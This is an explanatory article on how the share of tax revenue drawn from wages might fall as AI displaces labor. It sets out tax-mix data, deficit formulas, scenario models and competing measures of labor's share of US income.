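# Early fiscal indicators that state revenue is decoupling from human labor

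## What it means for state revenue to decouple from labor

Most states fund themselves with taxes, and most of those taxes fall on what people earn by working or on what they buy with their earnings. State revenue decouples from human labor when it comes to depend less on wages, or when it fails to keep pace with an economy in which wages make up a smaller share of income. Economists and AI researchers study this because AI systems may do work that people are now paid to do. Income that went to workers would then go to the owners of software, machines and companies, whom most tax systems treat differently. An early fiscal indicator is a statistic that would show such a change before it affected the budget.

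### How states raise money

Four kinds of tax bring in most government revenue. Individual income taxes fall on a person's income from all or most sources, including pay, interest, rent, dividends, and small-business profits. Payroll taxes, usually called social contributions in Europe, fall on wages. In the United States, employers and workers together owe 12.4 percent of earnings for Social Security, up to a yearly ceiling ($168,600 in 2024), and 2.9 percent of all earnings for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Corporate taxes fall on company profits. Consumption taxes fall on spending, through a value-added tax (VAT) in most rich countries and sales taxes and excises in the US.

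The mix of taxes varies considerably between countries. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) records how its 38 member countries, most of them rich, raised tax revenue in 2023, counting national, state and local taxes together.

| Percent of total tax revenue, 2023 | Individual income tax | Social contributions | Corporate tax | Consumption taxes | Property and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
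| OECD average | 23.7 | 25.5 | 11.9 | 31.3 | 7.7 |
| United States | 40.0 | 23.5 | 8.6 | 16.6 | 11.4 |
| Germany | 26.4 | 38.4 | 6.0 | 26.7 | 2.5 |
| Denmark | 57.2 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 28.2 | 6.0 |
| Ireland | 31.1 | 15.6 | 21.5 | 26.2 | 5.6 |
| Norway | 23.0 | 22.2 | 28.8 | 23.0 | 2.9 |

Social contributions are levied on wages by design. Individual income tax also comes mostly from wages. In a companion chapter, the OECD (2025) split income tax revenue by source of income for 29 countries and found that wages were the largest source in every one. On average, income tax on wages raised 6.0 percent of GDP, out of 8.6 percent for all individual income tax. Consumption taxes depend on wages indirectly, since wages pay for much of what households buy.

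Companies deduct wages before calculating taxable profit, so a dollar that moves from payroll to profit is subject to corporate tax instead of income and payroll taxes. Whether the treasury loses revenue depends on the rates. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) lists the top US rates as 37 percent on labor income, 21 percent on corporate profits, and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. Profit can be taxed at both the corporate and capital gains rates, for a combined rate of nearly 40 percent, when a top-bracket shareholder realizes a gain on it. But the second tax often goes unpaid, because shareholders can put off selling for decades, and retirement accounts and charitable endowments, which own a lot of American capital, have tax protection.

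### How much US federal revenue comes from labor

Three sources give different figures for the share of US federal revenue that comes from labor. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, puts individual income and payroll taxes at 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024 and describes both as collected from labor income. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), a Brookings Institution article, gives about three quarters. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), a later RAND brief, gives two thirds.

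Payroll and individual income taxes together bring in 84 percent of federal revenue, but that figure overstates labor's share because the individual income tax also falls on capital income. Korinek and Lockwood report that payroll taxes bring in about 36 percent of federal revenue and the individual income tax about 49 percent, with roughly a fifth of the income tax coming from business and investment income. Excluding that fifth leaves about 39 percent from income tax on labor, which brings labor's share to about 75 percent when added to payroll taxes.

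That count still treats retirement income as labor income, though some of it is a return on investment rather than deferred pay. Excluding retirement income moves the total toward Wenger's two thirds, which would require wages to supply about 31 of the 49 income-tax points. Business income is also hard to classify. The Tax Policy Center's *America At 250* notes that most US businesses pay no corporate tax; their proprietors and partners report the profits on their own income tax returns. A dentist who owns a practice earns partly as a worker and partly as an owner, and no statistician can separate the two exactly. Any figure from two thirds to three quarters is defensible, but someone building a warning indicator should use one count consistently, since switching from the Brookings method to the RAND brief's would look like a large fall in labor's contribution.

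All three figures also leave out state and local governments, which rely more on sales and property taxes. This affects international comparisons. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* compares the American 84 percent with 42 percent for income tax and national insurance in Britain, which makes the US look twice as dependent on such taxes. OECD figures, which use common definitions and include every level of government, put individual income taxes and social contributions at 63.5 percent of tax revenue in the US and 49.3 percent in Britain, a gap of 14 points.

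### Three things that "decoupling" can mean

Writers on the subject use one word for at least three events:

- Base shift: a lasting fall in the labor share (the part of an economy's output or income paid to workers as wages and benefits), whatever happens to tax receipts.
- Revenue-mix shift: a lasting fall in the part of state revenue that comes from taxes on labor.
- Revenue shortfall: a lasting fall in total receipts relative to output at unchanged tax law.

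In the simplest case these changes happen together, but each can happen alone, as a small invented economy shows. It produces 1,000 a year, of which workers receive 600 and owners of capital 400. The state taxes labor income at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent, and it has no consumption tax. These are effective tax rates, meaning tax paid divided by the income it falls on.

| Case | Labor income | Capital income | Tax on labor | Tax on capital | Receipts, percent of output | Labor taxes, percent of receipts |
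|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 600 | 400 | 180 | 60 | 24 | 75 |
| Base shift only | 500 | 500 | 180 | 60 | 24 | 75 |
| Revenue-mix shift only | 600 | 400 | 150 | 90 | 24 | 62.5 |
| Revenue shortfall only | 600 | 400 | 162 | 54 | 21.6 | 75 |
| All three | 500 | 500 | 150 | 75 | 22.5 | 66.7 |

The tax base can shift from labor to capital without changing how much revenue comes from each. For example, pay could fall to half of output but go to fewer, better-paid people, so that a progressive income tax takes 36 percent of it instead of 30. If owners also keep more of their gains in retirement accounts and unsold shares, the effective tax rate on capital could fall to 12 percent, and the treasury would collect the same amounts from labor and capital as before.

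The revenue mix can shift on its own, with no change in the economy, if the legislature cuts the rate on labor to 25 percent and raises the rate on capital to 22.5 percent. In the fourth row, revenue falls short because employers give more of their workers' pay as untaxed benefits and companies book profits in a low-tax country instead of the one where the activity takes place (profit shifting). These practices lower the effective rates on labor and capital by a tenth each.

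The last row is the case most people picture when they worry about AI. Income moves from workers to owners, tax rates don't change, and every measure falls.

Growth can hide even this effect. Suppose output rises to 1,200 while the labor share drops to 50 percent. Receipts climb from 240 to 270 but slip from 24 to 22.5 percent of output. Iselin and Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab project a similar pattern, as reported in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). Rapid AI growth adds up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, a gain of 3.3 percent, but the gain would be about twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares. If revenue at fixed shares grows roughly as fast as output, then receipts in their scenario rise in dollars but fall as a share of output.

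The same divergences appear in real tax data. In OECD data for 29 countries, the share of income tax that came from wages fell in 19 between 2011 and 2023, while income tax on wages rose relative to GDP in 18. Both happened in at least eight countries. Average total tax revenue then reached a record 34.1 percent of GDP in 2024, and the OECD (2025) links the rise in personal income tax to governments that raised effective rates on labor. Raising those rates can hide a shift in the tax base away from labor for years.

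US federal revenue has shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades because policymakers have generally acted to hold it steady, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). Steady total receipts are therefore weak evidence that the tax base is sound. This is also why the definition of a revenue shortfall includes the words "at unchanged tax law". Without them, Congress could eliminate the measured shortfall by raising taxes, and the statistic would miss the loss of revenue that forced the increase.

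Ireland shows the opposite error. Its tax revenue fell from 27.7 percent of GDP in 2010 to 21.7 percent in 2024, the largest drop in the OECD, so an indicator based on that ratio would have given a false alarm. The OECD attributes the fall largely to an exceptional jump in measured GDP in 2015. Income tax on wages fell by 1.9 percentage points of GDP between 2011 and 2023, but the share of Ireland's income tax revenue that came from wages rose.

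### Why people want a warning

The case for watching at all rests on two arguments, one about money and one about power.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026) make the argument about money most fully in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a technical companion to their article. They consider AI that can do essentially all economically valuable work and divide its fiscal effects into two stages. In the first, labor's role in production dwindles while people remain the main consumers. Labor taxes fail because no rate can collect more than all of labor income. As labor's share of output approaches zero, the most a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, also approaches zero. Consumption taxes can take over as the main source of revenue because a constant consumption tax amounts to a tax on labor income combined with a tax on existing wealth, so it reaches owners when they spend.

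In the second stage, consumption taxes also become less effective. Autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and absorb a growing part of it by building data centers and power plants to expand themselves. Little of that part becomes household purchases that a sales tax or VAT could reach. AI-run companies might reinvest nearly all their surplus and report hardly any taxable profit. The remaining option is to tax the AI systems' capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood compare choosing the rate to deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4 percent a year.

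The first stage would appear in the labor share and in payroll receipts, and the second as a fall in household consumption relative to output. A large VAT partly protects a state's revenue against the first stage, so the US, which has no VAT, has less protection.

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, does not expect even the first stage. It argues that displaced workers will mostly move into new occupations and industries, as in earlier waves of technology, and that governments should leave the tax base alone. A sound set of indicators would be one way to check that forecast. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, accepts the premise for argument's sake but doubts that the fiscal side is the hard part. Most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and corporate profits, whatever optimal tax theory recommends, and a world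 made rich by AI could afford to tax them more. Weinzierl worries more about the displaced workers and about whether people would still see the system as legitimate.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people might lose influence over their institutions without a sudden AI takeover, argues that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them for labor, taxes and military service. Following the historian Charles Tilly, it traces public education and wider political rights in part to this dependence. Rentier states, which live on outside income such as oil money, depend less on their citizens. Citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. If AI systems and their profits came to supply most tax revenue, ordinary states would drift the same way. They would have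 less reason to educate people or heed them, and would lose less by rolling back their liberties.

This second argument holds even if the state does not become poorer. Kulveit and colleagues allow that an AI-run government might collect more tax revenue than today's governments. They worry about a shift in the revenue mix away from labor, and would worry most if it happened in a country with a budget surplus. Total receipts alone would not show this shift.

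The main reply is that a state that taxes capital still depends on taxpayers. An oil state can raise money by selling a resource it owns, but a state that taxes AI profits must collect from shareholders, who can vote and challenge the tax in court. Weinzierl's argument against Korinek and Lockwood gives this reply some support, since he holds that taxing capital owners helps justify the political and economic system to everyone else. Norway, the obvious example, drew 28.8 percent of its tax revenue from corporate tax in 2023, much of it on oil and gas, and remains a democracy.

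This reply is only partly convincing. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still raises about 45 percent of its tax revenue from individual income tax and social contributions, so it is not an example of a state that can do without its workers. Where ownership is concentrated, shareholders with lawyers and votes are a small, wealthy group, and bargaining with them for revenue doesn't give a government a reason to bargain with anyone else. Taxes are also only one of the three links that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Fiscal statistics don't measure the other two, which are the police and army and the legal system.

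### What makes an indicator early

A government needs years to replace part of its labor taxes, because it has to design the new tax, pass it, and build an administration able to collect it. Korinek and Lockwood urge states to strengthen consumption taxes now for this reason. A warning is useful if it gives a government some of that time, and a statistic must meet three requirements to provide such a warning.

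An early indicator has to move before the budget does. Labor's share of income qualifies in principle, since income must shift before the tax revenue from it can. Total receipts and the deficit don't qualify, and the deficit also responds to spending, interest rates and elections.

An early indicator has to be published soon after the period it covers. The OECD's division of income tax by source would measure a shift in the revenue mix most directly, but it takes more than a year and a half to appear because tax offices must first finish assessing the year's returns. Belgium's figures for 2023 arrived in September 2025, and the American figures in the same edition stop at 2022. Ordinary revenue totals come out sooner, with provisional figures after about six months and final ones after about eighteen. Monthly payroll tax receipts are available sooner still, but they combine changes in employment,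 pay and tax law in one number.

An indicator of decoupling also has to be right nearly every time it signals a change. In the Netherlands, the wage part of income tax revenue fell from 64.2 percent in 2022 to 56.0 percent in 2023, a large drop for a series that usually changes slowly. It fell because the owners of closely held companies paid themselves their profits ahead of a 2024 tax reform, not because work had disappeared. Officials who had rewritten the tax code in response would have been reacting to a decision about when to pay out profits, and they would have found it harder to get a hearing the next time.

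## How large a shift would matter to a budget

A warning indicator needs a threshold. For a budget, the natural threshold is the fall in the labor share of income that would force a government to raise taxes, cut spending or borrow much more. Finding it requires a formula for how much revenue is lost when the labor share falls, and some idea of how spending would change over the same period.

### From the labor share to the deficit

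Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, reduce a welfare state's deficit to one line of arithmetic. Every term is a share of value added, a measure of output close to GDP:

deficit = E − tL × S − tK × (1 − S) − tC × (1 − E) − X

The deficit here leaves out interest on public debt. The other terms, with their values for the 27 countries of the European Union in 2023, are:

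- E is spending on public services such as health care, education and administration, 18.3 percent of value added.
- tL × S is revenue from taxes on labor. The effective tax rate on labor income, 37.0 percent, times the labor share, 51.9 percent, gives 19.2 percent of value added.
- tK × (1 − S) is revenue from taxes on capital. A rate of 19.6 percent on the remaining 48.1 percent of income gives 9.4 percent.
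- tC × (1 − E) is revenue from consumption taxes, which people pay on private purchases but not on public services. The rate is also 19.6 percent, by coincidence.
- X is everything else, meaning other taxes minus pensions, other cash benefits and remaining spending.

Only the two income-tax terms contain the labor share. Added together, they simplify:

tL × S + tK × (1 − S) = tK + (tL − tK) × S

If tax rates stay the same, receipts as a share of output change only when the labor share, S, changes. The change equals the labor tax rate minus the capital tax rate, times the change in S. The treasury loses the difference between the two rates on every dollar that moves from wages to profit.

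In the invented economy that produces 1,000 a year, labor income is taxed at 30 percent and other income at 15 percent, so a one-point fall in the labor share costs 0.15 percent of output. In an economy of $30 trillion, slightly less than US GDP, that is $45 billion a year until the share recovers or Congress changes the law.

A 15-point gap is a cautious figure for the United States. Price and Suresh estimate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor, which implies a gap of about 20 points if companies pay the full 21 percent. Shareholders' own taxes narrow the gap, and the 2025 tax law widens it by letting companies write off equipment immediately. In Europe, Bastani and colleagues find gaps of about 7 to 29 points. The table applies the formula to that range.

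| Gap between labor and capital tax rates | Cost of a 1-point fall in the labor share, percent of output | Cost of a 5-point fall | Cost of a 15-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points (Netherlands, Luxembourg) | 0.07 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| 15 points (round figure for the US) | 0.15 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 17.4 points (EU-27) | 0.17 | 0.87 | 2.61 |
| 29 points (Slovakia) | 0.29 | 1.45 | 4.35 |

These gaps are averages, and the income that shifts from pay to profit may not be taxed at the average rate. A low-paid American who owes no income tax still generates payroll taxes of 15.3 percent, so if that pay becomes profit taxed at 15 percent, the treasury loses almost nothing. If AI replaces an engineer whose pay was taxed at 35 percent, the treasury loses 20 cents on every dollar that becomes profit. Price and Suresh expect the second case to matter more, because high-paid office work supplies so much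 of federal revenue. An analyst who sees the labor share fall therefore needs to know whose pay shrank to estimate the lost revenue.

### What happens to spending

The formula covers only revenue. To find the effect on the whole deficit, Bastani and colleagues built a model economy with a market sector and a tax-funded public-service sector. In the model, AI lets machines do more tasks, and each newly automated task at first costs 20 percent less than before. In the main scenario, which is an illustration and not a forecast, machines take over a further 5 percent of all tasks in the market sector and 2.5 percent in public services.

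Output in the EU-27 then grows by 12 percent. Wages rise by 2.8 percent and capital income by 23 percent, so the labor share falls by about 4.5 points. Multiplying that fall by the 17.4-point gap gives a cost to the budget of 0.79 percent of value added. Public services add only 0.09 points. They rely heavily on people, so higher wages make them more expensive relative to other goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. In all, the deficit widens by 0.87 points, about two thirds of the 1.2 percent of GDP that the European Commission projects population aging will add to public spending between 2022 and 2070.

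The loss of tax base accounts for 83 to 95 percent of the rise in the deficit across the nine main scenarios, so an indicator based on the simple formula would capture most of the rise. Automating public services as fast as the market sector makes the deficit slightly larger, because the savings on those services are outweighed by the effect of moving more income from labor to capital.

The deficit rises by 0.41 points in Luxembourg and by 1.43 in Slovakia, and countries' ranking closely follows their tax gap. The gap, however, depends on how statisticians classify self-employed income. Greece ranks second among the 27 countries when Bastani and colleagues count all of this income as capital income, but twenty-third when they count two thirds of it as labor income. A country with many small businesses should compute its gap both ways before choosing a threshold.

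All of these results assume that governments expand public services as people get richer and want more of them. In the main scenario, services grow by 11.3 percent. If governments instead keep services at their current level, the deficit falls by 1.54 points rather than rising, while output grows by 14 percent. The treasury still loses 0.91 points to the shift in the tax base, but it saves 2.45 points because spending on services shrinks relative to the economy. Households would then buy 17 percent more private goods, while schools and hospitals would deliver no more than they do today. The deficit would stay unchanged if public services grew by 7.3 percent.

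The same fall in the labor share can therefore accompany a growing deficit or a shrinking one, depending on how generous the government is.

Two other assumptions affect the results. The model has full employment, so it leaves out unemployment benefits and the taxes that jobless people stop paying. Bastani and colleagues think it probably understates the damage as a result. The model also lets firms rent as much capital as they want at a fixed price. With a fixed stock of machines, which is closer to the short run, wages fall by 9 to 10 percent instead of rising, and the deficit grows by 0.47 points instead of 0.87. The loss from the tax base hardly changes.

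### When foreigners own the AI

The formula assumes that the owners who gain from automation pay tax in the country where it happens. If a hospital in Lisbon replaces clerks with software from a company in California, much of the income goes to shareholders whom Portugal may not be able to tax. Portugal then loses the whole tax on the clerks' wages, not just the difference between the labor and capital rates. It also loses the consumption tax on income that would have been spent at home.

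Bastani and colleagues estimate the effect of profits going abroad by supposing that foreign investors finance all the capital that automation adds, which sends about a fifth of capital income abroad. If each country taxes only its own residents' capital income, the deficit grows by 2.9 percentage points of value added instead of 0.87, and holding public services constant no longer prevents the increase. If countries tax capital income where the machines are used, the deficit grows by only 0.8 points, or by 0.2 with constant services. For a country that buys its AI from abroad, the rule on who may tax the profit can therefore matter more than the tax rate.

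The 2.9-point figure is based on other budget items staying constant as a share of domestic output. Domestic output grows much faster than residents' income in this case, so a government that tied pensions to residents' income would have a smaller deficit.

Ieong, Saputra and colleagues include the same leak in a simulation of an average OECD country in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* (Windfall Trust). Across six scenarios, cumulative tax revenue over ten years ranges from roughly flat to 15 percent lower. After they subtract the cost of supporting displaced workers, the worst case is 28 percent lower. The range is wide because the scenarios differ in many assumptions, and they offer it as a way to test assumptions, not as a prediction.

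The United States could gain from this leak because many of the leading AI companies are American. Their profits from European and Asian customers could add to the US tax base even as labor's share of US income falls. A US indicator based only on domestic wages would miss that gain, and a European indicator based only on domestic output would miss the loss.

### Why the price of AI matters

AI companies may not keep the wages that their systems replace. If many of them sell similar systems, competition could push prices down to the cost of running them, and customers would gain through cheaper goods. Price and Suresh account for this possibility in their study of US federal revenue. They vary whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI sellers charge monopoly prices or sell at cost. They consider each combination in a hypothetical economy where AI displaces all human labor and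 in a transition where it displaces 10 percent of the workforce.

When a few companies control AI, most of the lost wages become profit, and corporate tax makes up only part of the loss. When AI is cheap, much of the income disappears from the tax base, because businesses that compete with AI earn little or no profit. Prices may then fall across the economy, and GDP measured in dollars could shrink even if people produce and consume as much as before. Even if displaced workers find jobs at similar pay, the shock is as large as a recession. Wenger covers the same risk in a shorter brief and sets out options for stabilizing the tax base.

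The same 1,000-a-year economy shows what these cases would look like in the statistics. AI that costs almost nothing to run replaces a tenth of the economy's workers, who find no new jobs.

| Case | Output | Labor income | Capital income | Receipts | Labor share, percent | Receipts, percent of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 240 | 60.0 | 24.0 |
| AI sold at a monopoly price | 1,000 | 540 | 460 | 231 | 54.0 | 23.1 |
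| AI sold at cost | 940 | 540 | 400 | 222 | 57.4 | 23.6 |

With AI sold at cost, the treasury loses twice as many dollars as it does under monopoly, yet the labor share falls by less than half as much. The fall in the labor share understates the loss of wages because output falls too. Lower prices offset part of the government's loss, since 222 now buys what 236 bought before, but they don't reduce its debt, which is fixed in dollars. A state that owed 1,000, equal to a year's output, would now owe 106 percent of a year's output without any new borrowing.

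An analyst who watches only ratios would therefore rate the cheap-AI case as milder, so analysts should also track receipts in dollars, especially when the general price level is falling.

### Whether growth makes up the loss

ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* argues from dollar receipts that there is little to worry about. Its model starts in 2023, with a labor share of 57 percent, an average tax rate of 17 percent on labor income, and revenue of about $4.7 trillion. With normal growth and a stable labor share, revenue rises to about $4.9 trillion a year later. ITIF finds that the labor share would have to drop to about 52 percent in a single year to cancel that increase. To keep revenue below its starting level, the share would have to keep falling, to 47 percent in the second year and about 21 percent by the tenth. Over the past 73 years, the share has declined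 by an average of about 0.1 points a year.

ITIF's arithmetic is sound, but it subtracts the lost labor tax without adding the tax that owners would pay on their extra income. With that tax included, the labor share would have to fall even further before revenue dropped.

ITIF's model counts a loss only when revenue falls below $4.7 trillion, but revenue that stayed at that level for ten years while the economy grew would be a severe shortfall. By ITIF's numbers, a fall in the labor share from 57 to 21 percent would reduce revenue by 36 × 0.17, or about 6 percent of GDP, which is more than a third of what the federal government now collects. ITIF's growth rate of roughly 4 percent a year also includes inflation, so constant revenue would buy less each year. The government would have gone through a fiscal crisis long before the model showed any loss.

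The same problem appears on a smaller scale in the first year, when a drop to 52 percent leaves the treasury about $200 billion short of what it would have collected with a stable share. Whether that strains the budget depends on how much of the government's spending also grows with the economy.

Some spending grows more slowly than GDP. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*, which summarizes the work of Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, explains that US law raises retired people's Social Security benefits in line with prices, not wages. When AI makes the economy grow faster, those benefits shrink relative to GDP. Bastani and colleagues find the same effect in Europe. Cash benefits cost the EU-27 17.6 percent of value added, and in their main scenario that share falls by 2.0 points if benefits follow prices and by 1.5 points if they follow wages. Both reductions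 are larger than the 0.87 points that automation adds to the deficit.

So ITIF is right that growth can improve public finances even while labor's share declines. All four scenarios of Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner reduce US debt, by 39 to 49 percent of GDP over 30 years, according to Harvard GSAS's *How AI Might Impact Economy and What Government Could Do About It*. But the improvement comes mostly from spending growing more slowly than GDP. For most benefit programs other than Social Security, that slower growth reflects the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) projection method, not the law. Voters in a much richer country may not accept health care and pensions that don't improve.

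Faster growth also brings in more money directly. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) reports that one extra point of productivity growth a year, about what the technology boom of the late 1990s delivered, would raise annual tax revenue by $834 billion by 2036, or 1.8 percent of GDP. That would cover about a fifth of the deficit projected for that year. At a 15-point gap, the labor share would have to fall by 12 points to cancel the gain. A boom of that size could offset the revenue lost to a large shift away from labor, but a weak one could not. Axios reports that federal revenue in 2030 hardly changes in the Yale Budget Lab's slow-growth scenario.

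### The size of shift worth detecting

Half a percent of output is a reasonable threshold for a serious revenue loss, though there is no agreed one. In the United States that is $150 billion a year, about three quarters of the revenue that ordinary growth adds annually by ITIF's figures. Half a percent of output is also about 40 percent of the extra spending that the European Commission expects from aging over half a century, an increase that governments already treat as a major problem. A legislature could cover a loss of that size with moderate tax changes if it had a few years to prepare.

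Dividing half a percent by the tax gap gives the fall in the labor share that would cause the loss. That fall is 3.3 points with the US gap rounded to 15 points, and 2.9 points for the EU-27, so a shift of about 3 points is worth detecting in most large economies. The threshold would be about 7 points in the Netherlands and less than 2 in Slovakia. In a country that cannot tax the foreign owners of its AI, a fall of about 1 point would be enough.

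This threshold marks when a shift matters to a budget. It is little help in judging whether states will stop depending on their citizens, because a 3-point fall barely changes where revenue comes from. In the 1,000-a-year economy, it lowers labor taxes from 75 to about 73 percent of receipts. Someone who cares mainly about political power would need a threshold for the revenue mix, based on how governments behave rather than what they can afford.

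The speed of a shift matters as much as its size. Bastani and colleagues put the historical decline in the labor share at 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. At that pace, a 3-point fall takes 15 to 30 years, which ordinary budgeting can absorb. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which the US labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, an average of nearly 4 points a year. With a 15-point gap between the tax rates on labor and capital income, that fall would cost 2.25 percent of output, or $675 billion a year in today's economy. GDP growth in the same scenario reaches 15 percent a year, so receipts in dollars would probably still rise, and the effect on the budget would again depend on how fast spending grew.

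A fall of 3 points within five years is a workable test. Slow drift alone would not trigger it, because it requires a decline at least three times as fast as the historical one. The test would trigger well before a shift as large as the one in the extreme scenario was complete, though how early would also depend on the detection delay, the time a statistical test needs to tell a real decline from noise.

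## Measuring labor's share of income

An analyst has to choose a measure of the labor share before applying a test such as a 3-point fall within five years. For the third quarter of 2026, the US labor share was 52.7 percent by one measure and 49.6 percent by another. Other measures built from the same national accounts run as high as 77 percent. The measures differ only in what economists count as labor income and what they divide it by.

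### Two record lows

The best-known measure of labor's share comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and covers nonfarm businesses, about three quarters of the economy. The BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the share at 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The highest was 66.2 percent, in late 1960, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). The share averaged 62.4 percent in the 1980s and 61.7 percent in the 1990s, and has averaged 55.5 percent since 2020 (S&P Global, 2026). The latest fall has been quick, as the share was still 55.3 percent at the start of 2025, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026).

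The other headline measure divides the compensation of all employees (wages, salaries, benefits and employers' social contributions) by gross domestic income (GDI), the size of the economy measured by income. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* gives 53.0 percent for 2021, 51.7 for 2022 and 50.9 for 2025. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that the share was 49.6 percent in the third quarter and that 2026 is on track to be the first year below 50 percent since records began in 1929.

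| | BLS nonfarm business share | Compensation share of GDI |
|---|---|---|
| Labor income | Employees' compensation plus estimated pay for the self-employed | Employees' compensation only |
| Coverage | Nonfarm businesses | Whole economy |
| Denominator | Output, measured from production and spending | Income |
| Depreciation and sales-type taxes | Included | Included |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7 percent | 49.6 percent |

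BLS gets the higher figure partly because it includes the self-employed and leaves out the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which national accountants count as income although almost nobody works for it. BLS also leaves out government and nonprofits, which lowers its figure because their output consists largely of their workers' pay.

Both series can be at record lows because they share most of their numerator, and because both denominators include depreciation and tariffs, which have grown. Two record lows are therefore close to a single piece of evidence.

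### Who counts as a worker

The GDI measure counts none of the income of the self-employed as labor income, though much of what a self-employed plumber or family doctor earns is pay for work. Proprietors and partners received 6.7 percent of GDI in the second quarter of 2026, according to DiSalvo and York's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, an article from the Tax Foundation, a think tank. Counting all of that as labor income would raise the labor share for that quarter from 50.4 to 57.1 percent.

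BLS divides self-employment income between labor and capital. It assumes that the self-employed pay themselves the average hourly compensation of employees in their sector, and it counts the rest as capital income. If that average is $50, a law partner who works 2,500 hours and earns $1 million has $125,000 of labor income and $875,000 of capital income, even if the firm owns few assets.

Earnings like the partner's have grown faster than average pay, so this method has counted more and more income as capital income. DiSalvo and York estimate that it assigned less than a fifth of proprietors' income to capital in 1990 and about half today. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin found the same shift in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013) and attributed about a third of the fall in the published labor share to it.

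The result is similar with the newer figures. Moving 30 percent of proprietors' income from labor to capital lowers labor's share of GDI by 2 percentage points. That equals about 2.7 points of nonfarm business output, out of the 9-point fall in labor's share from its 1990s average.

Some economists avoid the guesswork by looking only at corporations, whose accounts list wages and profits separately. In US corporations outside finance, unit labor costs (compensation per unit of output) fell by 0.8 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while profit per unit rose by 18.7 percent. Labor's share falls when unit labor costs grow more slowly than prices, so it fell in these companies unless they cut their prices.

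The corporate measure has its own weakness because owners of small corporations can choose whether to call their income salary or profit. A surgeon who owns an incorporated practice might take $400,000 a year entirely as salary, or half as salary and half as profit. The work is the same, but the labor share is lower in the second case. Smith, Yagan, Zidar and Zwick studied this relabeling in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (2022). The Tax Reform Act of 1986 made it attractive for owners to turn their companies into "pass-throughs", whose profits appear on the owners' own tax returns. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economist Jared Bernstein cites Zidar and Zwick's estimate that relabeling explains about a third of the labor share's decline. Most of the relabeled pay is in professional services, finance and health care.

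Relabeling pay as profit changes the tax owed, so a budget office can't correct for it as an error the way a statistician can. Pass-through profit avoids the 2.9 percent Medicare tax that it would owe as salary, and a deduction can exempt up to a fifth of the profit from income tax. Together, these cost the treasury up to about 10 cents on each relabeled dollar for an owner in the top 37 percent bracket.

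BLS counts stock-based pay when shares vest or employees exercise their options, not when companies grant it, so the labor share misses pay that workers have earned but not yet received. This timing is right for fiscal purposes, since the government usually taxes that pay as wages at vesting or exercise.

### What to divide by

The choice of denominator matters more than the choice of numerator, because much of GDI never reaches a worker or an owner. Of each dollar of GDI in the second quarter of 2026, DiSalvo and York count 50.4 cents as compensation, 6.7 cents as proprietors' income, and nearly 17 cents as interest, rent and after-tax corporate profit. Depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software, accounted for nearly 17 cents. Taxes on production and imports, which include sales taxes, property taxes and tariffs, accounted for 7.0 cents, and corporate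 income tax for 2.8.

One quarter's figures can therefore produce very different labor shares.

| Labor income | Divided by | Labor share, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | GDI | 50.4 |
| Compensation plus half of proprietors' income | GDI | 53.8 |
| Compensation plus all proprietors' income | GDI | 57.1 |
| Compensation | GDI minus depreciation | about 60 |
| Compensation | GDI minus depreciation and production taxes | about 66 |
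| Compensation | GDI minus depreciation, production taxes and corporate tax | 68.3 |
| Compensation plus all proprietors' income | GDI minus depreciation, production taxes and corporate tax | 77.4 |

DiSalvo and York prefer the 68.3 percent figure, which somewhat overstates labor's share because it compares wages before income tax with profits after corporate tax. Adding corporate tax back to capital income lowers labor's share to about 66 percent and raises capital's from their range of 22.6 to 31.7 percent to roughly 25 to 34 percent. Capital's share is still far below the half that many headlines suggest. ITIF similarly objects to the headlines, arguing that a smaller share for wages doesn't automatically mean a larger one for shareholders.

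Production taxes have affected the labor share most since the US raised tariffs. Tariff revenue counts toward GDI but not toward pay or profit, so it lowers the share. *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026), by Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, removes these taxes from the denominator. By that measure, labor's share of private nonfarm business income fell from 69 percent in 2000 to 61 percent in 2022, and it did not fall between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026.

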